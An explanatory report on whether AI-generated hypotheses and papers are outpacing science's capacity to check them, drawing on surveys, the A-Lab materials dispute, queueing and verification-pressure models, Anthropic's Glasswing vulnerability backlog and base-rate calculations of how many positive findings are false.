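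A few systems produce whole papers. *Autonomous Research Agents* lists The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in 2024, and a 2025 successor. The 2024 version proposes an idea in machine learning, writes the code, runs the experiments, plots the results, drafts the paper and reviews it. Its developers put the cost at about $15 a paper. The successor's developers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers scored one highly enough to be accepted, and the team withdrew it as agreed. People had picked the three from a larger set of AI-written papers, and workshops accept work more readily than the main conference does.

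One replication at SCORE's average of $41,000 would cost as much as producing about 2,700 of these papers. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty of checking the papers, because their experiments run on computers and another team can rerun the code cheaply. Reading the papers is harder to avoid, and if three reviewers each spent two hours on every paper, reviewing all 2,700 would take more than 16,000 hours.

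### What scientists report about their own backlogs

*Conjecture Machines*, an essay from Google DeepMind, argues that the gap between ideas and tests is widening in most disciplines. It also concedes that most scientists already had plenty of ideas and struggled to know which to pursue. If so, a system that generates more ideas is of little use to them unless it also helps them choose, and the evidence that AI rankings do this well is thin. The essay does not measure the gap, but the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, which came out two months later, offers a first, indirect measurement.

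The survey covered 637 working scientists in the United States and Britain. Of these, 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large in a sample of this size. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that respondents chose experiments and data collection most often as their main constraint, though only about a quarter did so.

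The scientists also said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall reports that 89 percent of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of the time saved checking the AI's output. Forty-six percent spent more than a quarter, which would be over an hour and three quarters of a seven-hour saving. Most would still save time overall if they estimated both figures accurately, but people are often bad at such estimates.

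Answers like these can show what scientists notice in their own work, but not how large the backlog is. Someone whose list grew from 10 hypotheses to 12 would give the same answer as someone whose list grew from 10 to 1,000. The answers also cannot establish that AI made the list longer, since a cut in laboratory funding would have the same effect. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not assess the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering.

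If the online panels drew in too many heavy AI users, the results could be skewed, because those people might have longer backlogs or save more time than their colleagues. Google also has an interest in the results, since it sells AI and gains from reports of large time savings, and 15 of the study's 18 authors list an affiliation with Google or Google DeepMind. The company gains less from publicising how long scientists spend checking the output, which makes that result somewhat easier to believe. The backlog result, however, supports Google DeepMind's case for more public spending on laboratories to test AI-generated ideas.

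Usage logs avoid some of the problems of relying on memory. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests. This probably understates how much they check, because looking up a reference or running an experiment leaves no trace in the chat. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, carried out the study, and the scientists had all enrolled in a plan for researchers.

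Neither surveys nor logs count discoveries. In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disowned a widely cited preprint that had seemed to count them, saying it had no confidence in the data, according to an editor's note on Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). The preprint, which Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT posted in November 2024, reported that scientists with an AI tool discovered 44 percent more new materials.

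Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the survey, reports that scientists put nearly 30 percent of the time they saved into producing more research and about 20 percent into experiments and data collection.

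## What limits the number of experiments

Scientists can use the hours AI saves them to run experiments, but they also need laboratory space, instruments, materials and money. These determine a field's *checking capacity*, the number of findings it can test decisively in a given time. A company that doubles its computing power can have its agents write about twice as many hypotheses, but it still has the same number of incubators and technicians.

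### The steps of one experiment

Suppose a laboratory wants to follow up the liver organoid result by testing vorinostat in mice. The work has six main steps:

| Step | What takes the time | What AI or robots could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A committee reviews the plan for using animals | Drafting the application |
| Materials | Suppliers deliver drugs and antibodies, and mice with the right genes have to breed | Finding and ordering supplies |
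| Set-up | Staff rehearse the procedure, prepare doses and sort the mice into groups | Measuring out doses |
| Growth | Scars have to form, and the drug has to act on them | Almost nothing |
| Measurement | Staff prepare the tissue and wait for a shared microscope | Staining and imaging |
| Analysis | Someone measures the scarring in each image and compares the groups | Most of it |

Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that approvals and mouse breeding can each take many months, and that some diseases cannot be studied in mice until the animals have aged. The laboratory first needs a grant, and even a successful application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. By these rough figures, most of the waiting is in steps that software barely affects.

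Institutions could remove some of these delays. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Capable built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept vets on standby. Blekhman credits these arrangements, not the AI, for the speed. But a 24-hour cycle can reveal only effects that appear within a day. In the organoid experiment, the Stanford laboratory measured the scarring 4 to 12 days after adding the drugs.

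### Amdahl's law and weak links

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that is sped up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. Suppose planning takes 5 percent of a two-year project, or about five weeks, and AI makes it a hundred times faster. Then S = 1/(0.95 + 0.0005), or about 1.052. The project takes 4.95 percent less time and ends about five weeks early. Instant planning would save only about nine more hours. To finish in a tenth of the time, the laboratory would have to speed up steps that fill at least 90 percent of the project.

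This calculation concerns the length of one project, but a field can run many projects at once. A laboratory with 40 incubator places, each occupied for 25 days per test, can run about 580 tests a year. Buying 40 more places would double that, even though no single test would finish sooner. Faster planning would add tests only if some places were empty.

The calculation also assumes that the laboratory runs the same experiments as before. If better planning lets the laboratory avoid a year of failed attempts, it saves far more than five weeks.

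Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. In a *weak links* model, tasks depend on one another, so the slowest-improving tasks hold back total output. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds such a model, in which machines gradually take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas. According to Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a paper also called *AI in Science*, output in the model is only 4 percent above its usual path after 20 years and 19 percent above it after 40. They also cite Jones's estimate that infinite automation of all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by just 50 percent. Amdahl's law gives the same answer, because 1/(1 − 1/3) is 1.5. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

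These forecasts depend heavily on how far a gain in one task can make up for a lack of progress in another. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's model of research multiplies together a team's productivity in posing questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. Taken literally, a hundredfold gain in generating ideas would make science a hundred times more productive, which is hard to believe if laboratories' capacity to test those ideas stays the same. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a more optimistic model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can take off despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In a laboratory, that would mean automating the bench work as well as the planning.

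### What automated laboratories can run

In automated laboratories, robots carry out the experiments, and in some, software also chooses the next one. Robots work fastest on small, uniform tests. Those at the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* An experiment here seems to mean one tiny well of cells that the robots treat and photograph. Testing the invented scarring drug discussed earlier required about 64 organoids in each of two groups. If each well could hold one organoid, Recursion could make about 17,000 such comparisons a week, but only on questions that a picture of cells can answer.

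Other systems are also good at repeating one procedure with small changes and scoring each result with an instrument. Ginkgo Bioworks, which builds laboratory robots, connected its equipment to an OpenAI agent, which ran more than 36,000 reactions and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent compared with a published benchmark. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review, describes a system that can make and measure an estimated 216 thin-film devices, such as solar cells, in a working day.

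Robots can do much less for a clinical trial or a study of ageing mice. Google DeepMind, which is itself investing in automated laboratories, says they suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are still at an early stage. They also need people on call. Scientific American reports that when a rack jams or a sample spills overnight at one laboratory in Berkeley, the system wakes a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem remotely.

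Governments and companies are nevertheless spending heavily. In December 2025 the US energy secretary opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at a national laboratory in Washington state. The system is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme on AI for science that has awarded hundreds of millions of dollars. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of automated facilities, according to Google DeepMind. The chip maker Nvidia and the drug company Eli Lilly have announced a five-year laboratory worth up to $1 billion.

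Useful systems can cost much less. The Innovative Genomics Institute in California studies the gut microbes of cattle with a $1 million set-up, one automation engineer and one microbiologist. Most of these projects aim to discover new drugs, materials or treatments, so the capacity they add will not automatically go to replications.

### The A-Lab's 41 new materials

The A-Lab, the Berkeley laboratory with the overnight alerts, makes crystalline powders. Its robots mix ingredients, bake them, grind up the product and scan it with X-rays. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks, and software compares that pattern with those expected from known and predicted crystals. If the target material makes up half the product or less, the software tries another recipe. The scan takes eight minutes, but each batch needs more than two hours of slow warming and then four hours at full temperature.

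In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had attempted 58 novel compounds in 17 days and made 41 of them. It ran about 21 experiments a day during that period, which was faster than usual. The paper's supplementary notes list 2,455 samples over a year and a half, or between four and five a day.

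Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon questioned the A-Lab's results on social media, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University joined him in a fuller analysis, according to Chemistry World (2024). In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they and their co-authors concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials.

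Leeman and colleagues examined 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as clear successes, including two that needed human help. They found at least one serious error in the analysis of 35 of them. For 18 compounds, the proposed crystal structure fitted the X-ray pattern too poorly to support the identification. For eight compounds, the team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted. Three compounds were already in a standard database.

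The most common error, which affected 24 compounds, involved disorder. In a crystal with two metals, the atoms may sit in a fixed pattern or share the same positions at random. Random arrangements are hard to calculate, so the database that supplied the A-Lab's targets listed only ordered crystals. An ordered version of a known disordered crystal therefore counted as new. Chemists can often distinguish the two with X-rays, but this may fail when the metals have similar numbers of electrons, as tin and antimony do. Five of the A-Lab's compounds were probably disordered crystals that chemists had described in the 1980s.

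The critics had to reconstruct the X-ray patterns from published graphs, and they did not present their own fits as definitive. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, defended the results. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

*Nature* published an *Author Correction* in January 2026, more than two years after the original paper. In it, Szymanski and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 compounds, judging four inconclusive and removing one that had been included in the software's training data by mistake. The success rate fell from 71 percent to 63 percent, or 36 of 57 targets. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success.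 Its new title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, omits the word "novel".

The two sides still disagree about some of the compounds, but their positions are closer than their headline numbers are. The A-Lab may well have made many of its targets in a disordered form, as the corrected paper allows, and those forms may also have been known for decades, as the critics argued.

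The A-Lab could make samples faster than its software could reliably identify them, so more furnaces would not have prevented the misidentifications. Finding the errors required chemists who knew which familiar crystals to rule out. Telling some ordered crystals from their disordered counterparts would have required a second kind of measurement. According to Chemspeed's *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (2025), autonomous laboratories often judge a reaction by a single technique, whereas chemists working by hand tend to use several.

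A similar error has occurred since. Microsoft researchers used an AI system called MatterGen to design a supposedly new compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and then made it. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) showed that the product was essentially a crystal first reported in 1971 and included in MatterGen's training data.

### How automation could still raise capacity

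Large gains are still possible despite these limits. Robots are getting cheaper, and Ginkgo now rents out its equipment over the internet, so a scientist can order an experiment without buying a laboratory. Running tests in parallel also helps when a process can't be sped up. For example, each of the A-Lab's four furnaces can bake up to eight samples in the time one would take. Software for identifying crystals can improve too, and its developers now have a list of errors to fix from the A-Lab dispute.

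Simulation can replace some physical tests. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, note that calculating whether a material should be stable takes hours, while trying to make it can take months. But the calculation is only a proxy for the experiment. The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets, and its team traced three of those failures to probable errors in the calculations. The team found these probable errors because the lab had tried to make the materials. AI agents can help check published analyses by rerunning them, but this produces no new data.

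Laboratories can also get more from their tests by choosing them well. If two A-Lab recipes produce the same intermediate substances at a low temperature, the software tests only one of them at higher temperatures, on the assumption that both would give the same final result. For some targets, this cut the number of recipes to try by up to 80 percent. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for research, goes further and argues that most Nobel-level discoveries depend on intelligence, not on the number of experiments.

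If Beam is right, better planning could save much more than the five weeks in the Amdahl example, mainly by reducing the number of experiments scientists need to reach a finding. But a laboratory replicating the vorinostat result would still have to grow enough organoids to detect the effect, however good the choice of drug was.

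## What happens when findings arrive faster than checks

Let a be the number of new findings that reach a field in a year, and c the number that the field can check. Whenever a is larger than c, the backlog of untested findings grows by a − c that year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both start at 100. AI then doubles the number of new findings every year, while new staff and equipment raise checking capacity by 10 percent a year.

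| Year | New findings | Capacity | New findings the field could check | Waiting at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 55% | 90 |
| 2 | 400 | 121 | 30% | 369 |
| 3 | 800 | 133 | 17% | 1,036 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 146 | 9% | 2,490 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 161 | 5% | 5,528 |

If no more findings arrived after year five and capacity kept growing at the same rate, the field would still need about 15 years to clear the backlog. Doubling capacity from the start would delay the fall in the share of new findings checked by only about a year. The field could then check 10 percent of new findings in year five, close to the 9 percent it could check in year four without the doubling.

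These results depend on arrivals continuing to double. If arrivals instead rose only once, by a third, the backlog would peak at about 36 findings and disappear in year five. A third is roughly the difference in output that Kusumegi and colleagues found between physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists who write with AI and those who don't. The survey reports of growing backlogs fit either case.

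### Waiting near full capacity, and giving up

The table shows no backlog at the start because it assumes that findings arrive evenly. In practice they come in bursts. During a slow month some capacity goes unused, and the field can't save it for a busy one.

The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has one team that checks findings in the order they arrive, with random arrivals and random checking times. The average time from a finding's arrival to the end of its check is 1/(c − a) years, where c is the number of findings the team can check in a year and a is the number that arrive. If the team can check 100 findings a year and receives 50, the average is about a week. With 90 arrivals it is five weeks, and with 99 it is a year. As arrivals approach 100, the average grows without limit. Several teams sharing one list would shorten the waits, but the average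 would still grow without limit as arrivals approached their combined capacity. A field that wants quick checks therefore has to pay for some capacity that sits idle much of the time.

Researchers also give up on old hypotheses, which can stop a backlog from growing. Suppose 200 hypotheses arrive every year, the field can test 100, and researchers drop a fifth of the backlog each year. The backlog levels off at 500, when the 100 hypotheses they drop each year offset the 100 they can't test.

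When the number of new findings keeps doubling, the backlog never levels off. In the example above, the field could test new findings first and, at the end of each year, drop everything left from earlier years. That would cut the year-five backlog from 5,528 to 3,039, but the field would still check only 5 percent of that year's findings.

### Cheap claims and costly checks

Journals and conferences can't wait 15 years to accept or reject a paper, so when reviewers can't check its claims, they rely on other signs of quality. One such sign used to be the effort needed to produce a plausible paper. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) argues that AI has greatly reduced that effort without comparably reducing the effort needed to check a paper. By this account, the old filters work only while the effort of checking one paper, multiplied by the number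 of papers, stays within the community's capacity.

Some institutions have already reacted. According to Ma, the preprint server arXiv began requiring computer science survey articles to pass peer review before posting in October 2025, because AI had made them so easy to write.

Ma doubts that better AI would solve the problem by itself, because paper mills, which sell papers to people who need publications, can keep using cheap, unreliable systems however good the best ones become. Ma also argues that checking scales poorly because the work has to be repeated for each paper and each reader. This second argument is weaker, since a program that looks for a common statistical error can be written once and run on thousands of papers, and everyone can use the results. Ma's own remedy also relies on doing work once and reusing it. Authors would record their claims, evidence and assumptions in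 a linked diagram, so that readers need not reconstruct the argument from prose. This would expose gaps in reasoning but would not produce new data.

### Verification pressure

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models the same imbalance mathematically. It defines the *effective cost* of a check as its ordinary cost divided by how decisive it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If decisiveness means the chance of settling the question, a $41,000 replication that settles it half the time has an effective cost of $82,000. A simulation that costs little to run may still have a high effective cost, because it may not resemble the real world closely enough to settle anything.

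*Verification pressure* is then

Λ = R × C / B

where R is the number of claims that arrive in a given time, C is the effective cost of checking one, and B is the resources available for checking. At a pressure of 1 or below, the community can check everything. Above 1, it can check a share q = 1/Λ. In year five of the backlog example the pressure is 3,200/161, or about 20, so q is about 5 percent.

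In this model the unchecked papers don't wait. Reviewers score them by *proxies*, features that are easier to judge than truth, such as polished writing or a small gain on a standard benchmark. A checked paper receives a score equal to its true scientific value, and an unchecked one receives its true value plus a random error. *Truth-coupling* is the correlation between scores and true values across all papers. A value of 1 means that scores match true values perfectly, and a value near 0 means that they reveal almost nothing. You and colleagues derive the formula

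truth-coupling = (1 + (1 − q)²r)^(−1/2)

Here r (not Pearson's r) is the variance of the proxy errors divided by the variance of the true values. r is large when proxies are unreliable, or when papers differ so little in value that even small errors outweigh the differences.

The paper gives two invented examples. When pressure is 2 and r is 5, reviewers check half the papers, and truth-coupling is 1/√(1 + 0.25 × 5), or 0.67. When pressure is 10 and r is 100, they check a tenth of the papers, and truth-coupling is 1/√(1 + 0.81 × 100), or 0.11.

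### An error in the formula

The formula understates the damage, because it gives every paper a blend of the checked and unchecked scores. Blending multiplies each paper's error by 1 − q, and therefore multiplies the variance of the errors by (1 − q)². But the process that You and colleagues describe has reviewers check some papers and not others. A checked paper has no error, while an unchecked one has all of it, so the variance falls only to 1 − q of its original size. The formula should be

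truth-coupling = (1 + (1 − q)r)^(−1/2)

When q is a half, for example, halving the error on every paper would leave a quarter of the variance, while removing the error from half the papers would leave half. According to a supporting footnote in the paper, venues decide once per paper, so the errors don't average out.

The corrected formula lowers truth-coupling from 0.67 to 0.53 in the first case. In the second case it barely changes, from 0.11 to 0.10, because reviewers check so few papers. The correction matters more for a field trying to stay reliable. With an r of 5, the original formula implies that reviewers must check 78 percent of papers to reach a truth-coupling of 0.9, while the corrected one implies 95 percent.

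Either way, the damage depends heavily on r, which the paper doesn't estimate for any real field. If reviewers checked nothing, truth-coupling would be 1/√(1 + r). With an r of 0.1, that is still 0.95, so a field with excellent judges could manage with very few checks.

However, AI could make r larger. Suppose an author tries many variants of a method and reports only the best score. The paper models this with a distribution in which most variants gain little and a few gain a lot. An agent can try 1,000 variants overnight. Under one plausible assumption about how rare large gains are, the best of those attempts typically shows about nine times the gain of a single attempt, even if none of that gain would appear in a rerun.

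### When being right stops paying

The second half of the model concerns authors. Each author divides one unit of effort between making the work true and making it look good to reviewers who won't check it. If e is the share spent on truth, the author's expected payoff is

f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e)

The function f(e) is the benefit of careful work, which rises with effort e, but by less with each added unit. Gamma (γ) measures how much an author gains from polishing the proxies when nobody checks. Averaging over checked and unchecked papers is valid because an author doesn't know in advance whether anyone will check.

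Authors shift effort from proxies to truth until a little more effort on truth would earn no more than the same effort on proxies. If even the first bit of effort on truth earns no more than that, their best choice is to put no effort into truth. This happens when (1 − q)γ, the return on proxies, is at least f′(0), the return on that first bit.

Suppose f(e) = 2e − e², so that f′(0) is 2. If γ is 1, an author should spend about 78 percent of effort on truth in year one of the backlog example, when the field can check 55 percent of new findings, and about 53 percent in year five. If AI writing tools raise γ to 2.2, those shares fall to about half in year one and zero in year five.

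You and colleagues call this collapse a "mathematical inevitability" if claims and the ease of imitation keep growing while checking capacity stays fixed. Growth in claims alone would not be enough, because 1 − q can never exceed 1, so the collapse requires γ to be at least f′(0) however few papers anyone checks. In the example, a γ of 1 would leave authors spending half their effort on truth even if all checking stopped. The model also leaves out reasons to be careful that don't depend on reviewers, such as wanting to know the answer or having to build on one's own results. Random audits with penalties would give authors another reason to be careful.

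The warning about reputation is better supported. The collapse condition doesn't contain r, so a field's scores can still track the truth well while its authors are losing their reasons to be careful. A journal's good record may therefore show only that it faced little pressure in the past.

One proposal is for AI systems to run checks instead of imitating reviewers' opinions. For example, if a paper reports a gain of half a percentage point on an image-recognition test, an agent could retrain the system several times with different random starting points and see whether the gain persists. This would allow more checks in fields whose experiments run on computers.

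### Mo's forecast for the next five years

Mo (2026) suggests in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that the gap between scientific output and people's ability to check it could widen by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years.

The figure is based on *time horizons*, a measure of AI progress used by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Mo assumes that they will keep doubling every four or seven months for five years, which gives between 8 and 15 doublings. Eight doublings would multiply the time horizon by 256, and 15 would multiply it by 32,768.

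But task length does not measure the number of findings. METR (2026) explains that a time horizon measures how much consecutive human work a model can replace at a 50 percent success rate. An agent whose horizon rises from four hours to eight might write a single, more thorough analysis instead of two. The number of findings also depends on how many agents people pay to run and how many results are worth reporting. Output might barely increase while agents can do only parts of a study, then jump once they can complete whole studies. The true factor could therefore be smaller or larger than Mo's.

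Mo also assumes that human checking capacity stays constant. Growth of 10 percent a year would lower the range only to about 150 to 19,000, so this assumption matters less than the confusion between length and number. It would matter much more if AI took over the checking. Mo objects that people who can't trust AI-generated science without a check can't trust an AI-generated check either, so the chain has to end in human judgement. That is a good argument against relying on an AI reviewer's opinion, but it is weaker when the check produces something people can quickly confirm themselves, such as an input that crashes a program.

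### A measured backlog in software security

Such crashes are part of the evidence in software security, one of the few areas with published counts of an AI-generated backlog. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the people who maintain the software.

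On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the reported flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic also publishes a higher count of 629, which includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. That makes about 12 percent. The following counts come from the disclosure dashboard of Anthropic (2026):

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
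|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The gap between reported and patched flaws exists partly because maintainers who have confirmed a flaw still have to write and release a fix. The second row is closer to the scientific problem, because more than 31,000 candidates had not had an outside review. Anthropic says human review limits the speed of the whole process.

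By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Over the next five months or so, Anthropic reported 3,491 more and maintainers patched another 532. The number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, even though the share patched doubled.

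Some reports also became outdated. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity notes that the ledger listed 2 duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 in November. He argues that the longer a flaw waits, the more likely someone else is to find it first. The timing of the increase is hard to interpret because Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches.

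Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it remains "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It now sends some reports, including 3,225 of the 5,087 in the table, straight to maintainers, who must check them for false positives. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed nine. Outside firms had confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they reviewed. The 34 curl reports can't overturn that figure, but it covers only the sixth of candidates that the firms reviewed. Both companies have an interest in these numbers, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

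### Whether a backlog does any harm

Many scientists would not be alarmed by a long list of untested ideas, because they have always had more ideas than they could test, and a longer list gives them more to choose from. Suppose one hypothesis in 100 would lead to an important discovery. At the start of the backlog example, the field tests all 100 hypotheses and makes one discovery. In year five there are 3,200 new hypotheses, 32 of them important, and the field can test 161. If it chooses at random, it should still find one or two of the important ones. If it could rank them perfectly, it would find all 32, and none of the 3,039 left untested would be important.

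This argument depends on the extra hypotheses being as good as the old ones. If only one in 1,000 were important, random testing would find one about every six years, and the field would have to rank hypotheses well just to match what it achieved before AI. The software data give some reason for caution about how well anyone can do that, since a ranking is little help in deciding where to start if it puts nearly everything near the top. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

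The same data also offer some support for the relaxed view. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, so most of those flaws could apparently have waited without causing harm. But the count covers only published flaws, which makes it weak evidence about the candidates nobody has reviewed.

The relaxed view works much less well for published findings, because other scientists may cite them and plan experiments around them before anyone checks them.

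## What share of unchecked findings is likely to be false

The risk of building on an unchecked finding depends on how likely it is to be false. Researchers can estimate this for a whole field from the *base rate* (the share of tested hypotheses that are true), the statistical power of the tests, and the p-value threshold for calling a result positive. Together these give the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of positive results that are true.

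### How the base rate changes what a positive result means

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used this calculation to argue that false findings outnumber true ones in many fields. If b is the base rate and α is the threshold, true positives make up b × power of all the hypotheses tested, and false positives make up another (1 − b) × α. So

PPV = (b × power) / (b × power + (1 − b) × α)

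With a power of 80 percent and a threshold of 0.05, testing 10,000 hypotheses gives these results:

| Base rate | True positives | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |

The experiments are equally good in every row. At a base rate of 1 percent, most positive results are false because so many of the hypotheses tested are false.

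Suppose other laboratories replicate all 575 positives in the last row, with the same power and threshold. About 64 of the 80 true findings pass, along with about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 72 percent of the findings that pass are true. (If a replication must also match the direction of the original result, only about 12 false findings pass, and the share rises to 84 percent.) Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives a simpler way to calculate this. Each positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the power divided by the threshold, which is 16 here. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 16 to 99 after the first test, and reach 256 to 99 after the replication.

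The field could instead require a p-value below 0.005 from the start. Keeping the power at 80 percent would then take about 70 percent more data in each of the 10,000 tests, and 62 percent of the positive results would be true. Replicating only the positives adds 575 tests, or about 6 percent, and gives a better result, though it discards 16 true findings.

In real fields, the PPV is often lower than in the table. The ten-organoid experiment described earlier had a power of just under 20 percent. At a base rate of 10 percent, that would lower the PPV from 64 to about 30 percent. Ioannidis also accounts for bias, such as changing the outcome after seeing the data. If bias turns a tenth of the results that would otherwise have been negative into positive ones, the PPV falls from 94 to 85 percent at a base rate of 50 percent, and from 14 to 5 percent at a base rate of 1 percent.

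Genetics had a similar problem before AI. In one of Ioannidis's examples, researchers test 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten really affect the risk of schizophrenia. A variant that barely crosses the 0.05 threshold has about a 0.12 percent chance of being one of those ten. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently.

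Statisticians have disputed how far Ioannidis's argument goes. Goodman and Greenland (2007) agree that more claims are false than many people suppose, but call his proof partly circular because its model assumes that no study can provide strong evidence. For example, the formula above treats p-values of 0.04 and 0.00001 alike, though the second is much harder to explain by chance. It therefore works better for a large set of positive results than for any one of them. In 2014, Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek used published p-values instead of assumed base rates and estimated that only about 14 percent of medical findings were false.

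The formula can also estimate the base rate from the share of published positive results that are true. If that share is about half, as SCORE's replication rate roughly suggests, the base rate was about 6 percent with no bias, or about 15 percent with the amount of bias in the example above. These estimates are crude, since some findings that failed to replicate may be real but weak, but they give a rough human baseline for judging AI's guesses.

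### Picking the best of many candidates

An AI system that generates thousands of candidates has to choose a few for the laboratory, usually by scoring each one. Each score reflects both real merit and luck, and the highest-scoring candidate usually has a lot of both.

The size of this effect depends on how closely the scores correlate with merit. When Evans compared the ratings of three AI judges with those of working scientists, no correlation exceeded 0.35. Suppose an AI system's scores have a correlation of 0.35 with true merit. The best-scoring of 10 candidates will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, but its true merit will be only about 0.5 above. For the best of 1,000, the figures are about 3.2 and 1.1. A longer list yields a better winner, but however long the list is, about two thirds of the winner's apparent lead is luck.

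Better judges would shrink that share. Evans describes a model trained on the scientists' ratings. In 67 percent of pairs, it picked the biology hypothesis that a scientist thought more likely to be true. But the model learned to predict opinions, and the scientists tended to give higher probabilities to ideas that resembled their own, so it may have learned some of that preference too.

Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field, that AI-generated ideas often get worse once someone implements them. Chenglei Si and colleagues tested this in research on language models by randomly assigning researchers to carry out ideas from either people or an AI model. Reviewers' scores fell further between the proposal and the finished project for the AI ideas than for the human ones. The study concerned computer experiments and relied on reviewers' judgements,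 so it doesn't measure the share of AI hypotheses that are true, but it does show that a proposal's score can be a poor guide to how the project will turn out.

### Mistakes that one model repeats

The calculations so far assume that errors in different tests are independent, but findings from one AI system may share a mistake. For example, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* acknowledges that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, has access to few negative results and may repeat errors from unreliable studies. If one influential paper is wrong, every hypothesis that Co-Scientist builds on it may be wrong too.

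Shared errors make a large body of evidence much weaker than it seems. If the errors in any two studies have a correlation of 0.2, the average of 100 studies is about as precise as the average of five independent ones, and adding another 900 studies barely helps. Evans simulates a field in which AI allows more studies but gives them a common bias. The extra studies reduce the random error but not the bias, so fields that already have plenty of studies gain little from AI and can end up further from the truth. Because the simulation's settings are invented, it shows only that this could happen.

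Replication is unlikely to expose a false positive if it repeats the error that produced it. Suppose that 100 of the 495 false positives in the earlier example came from a flaw in a laboratory procedure that the AI system recommended, and that the replicating laboratories followed the same procedure. All 100 would probably pass again, along with about 20 of the other 395. Of the findings that passed replication, 35 percent would then be true, instead of 72 percent.

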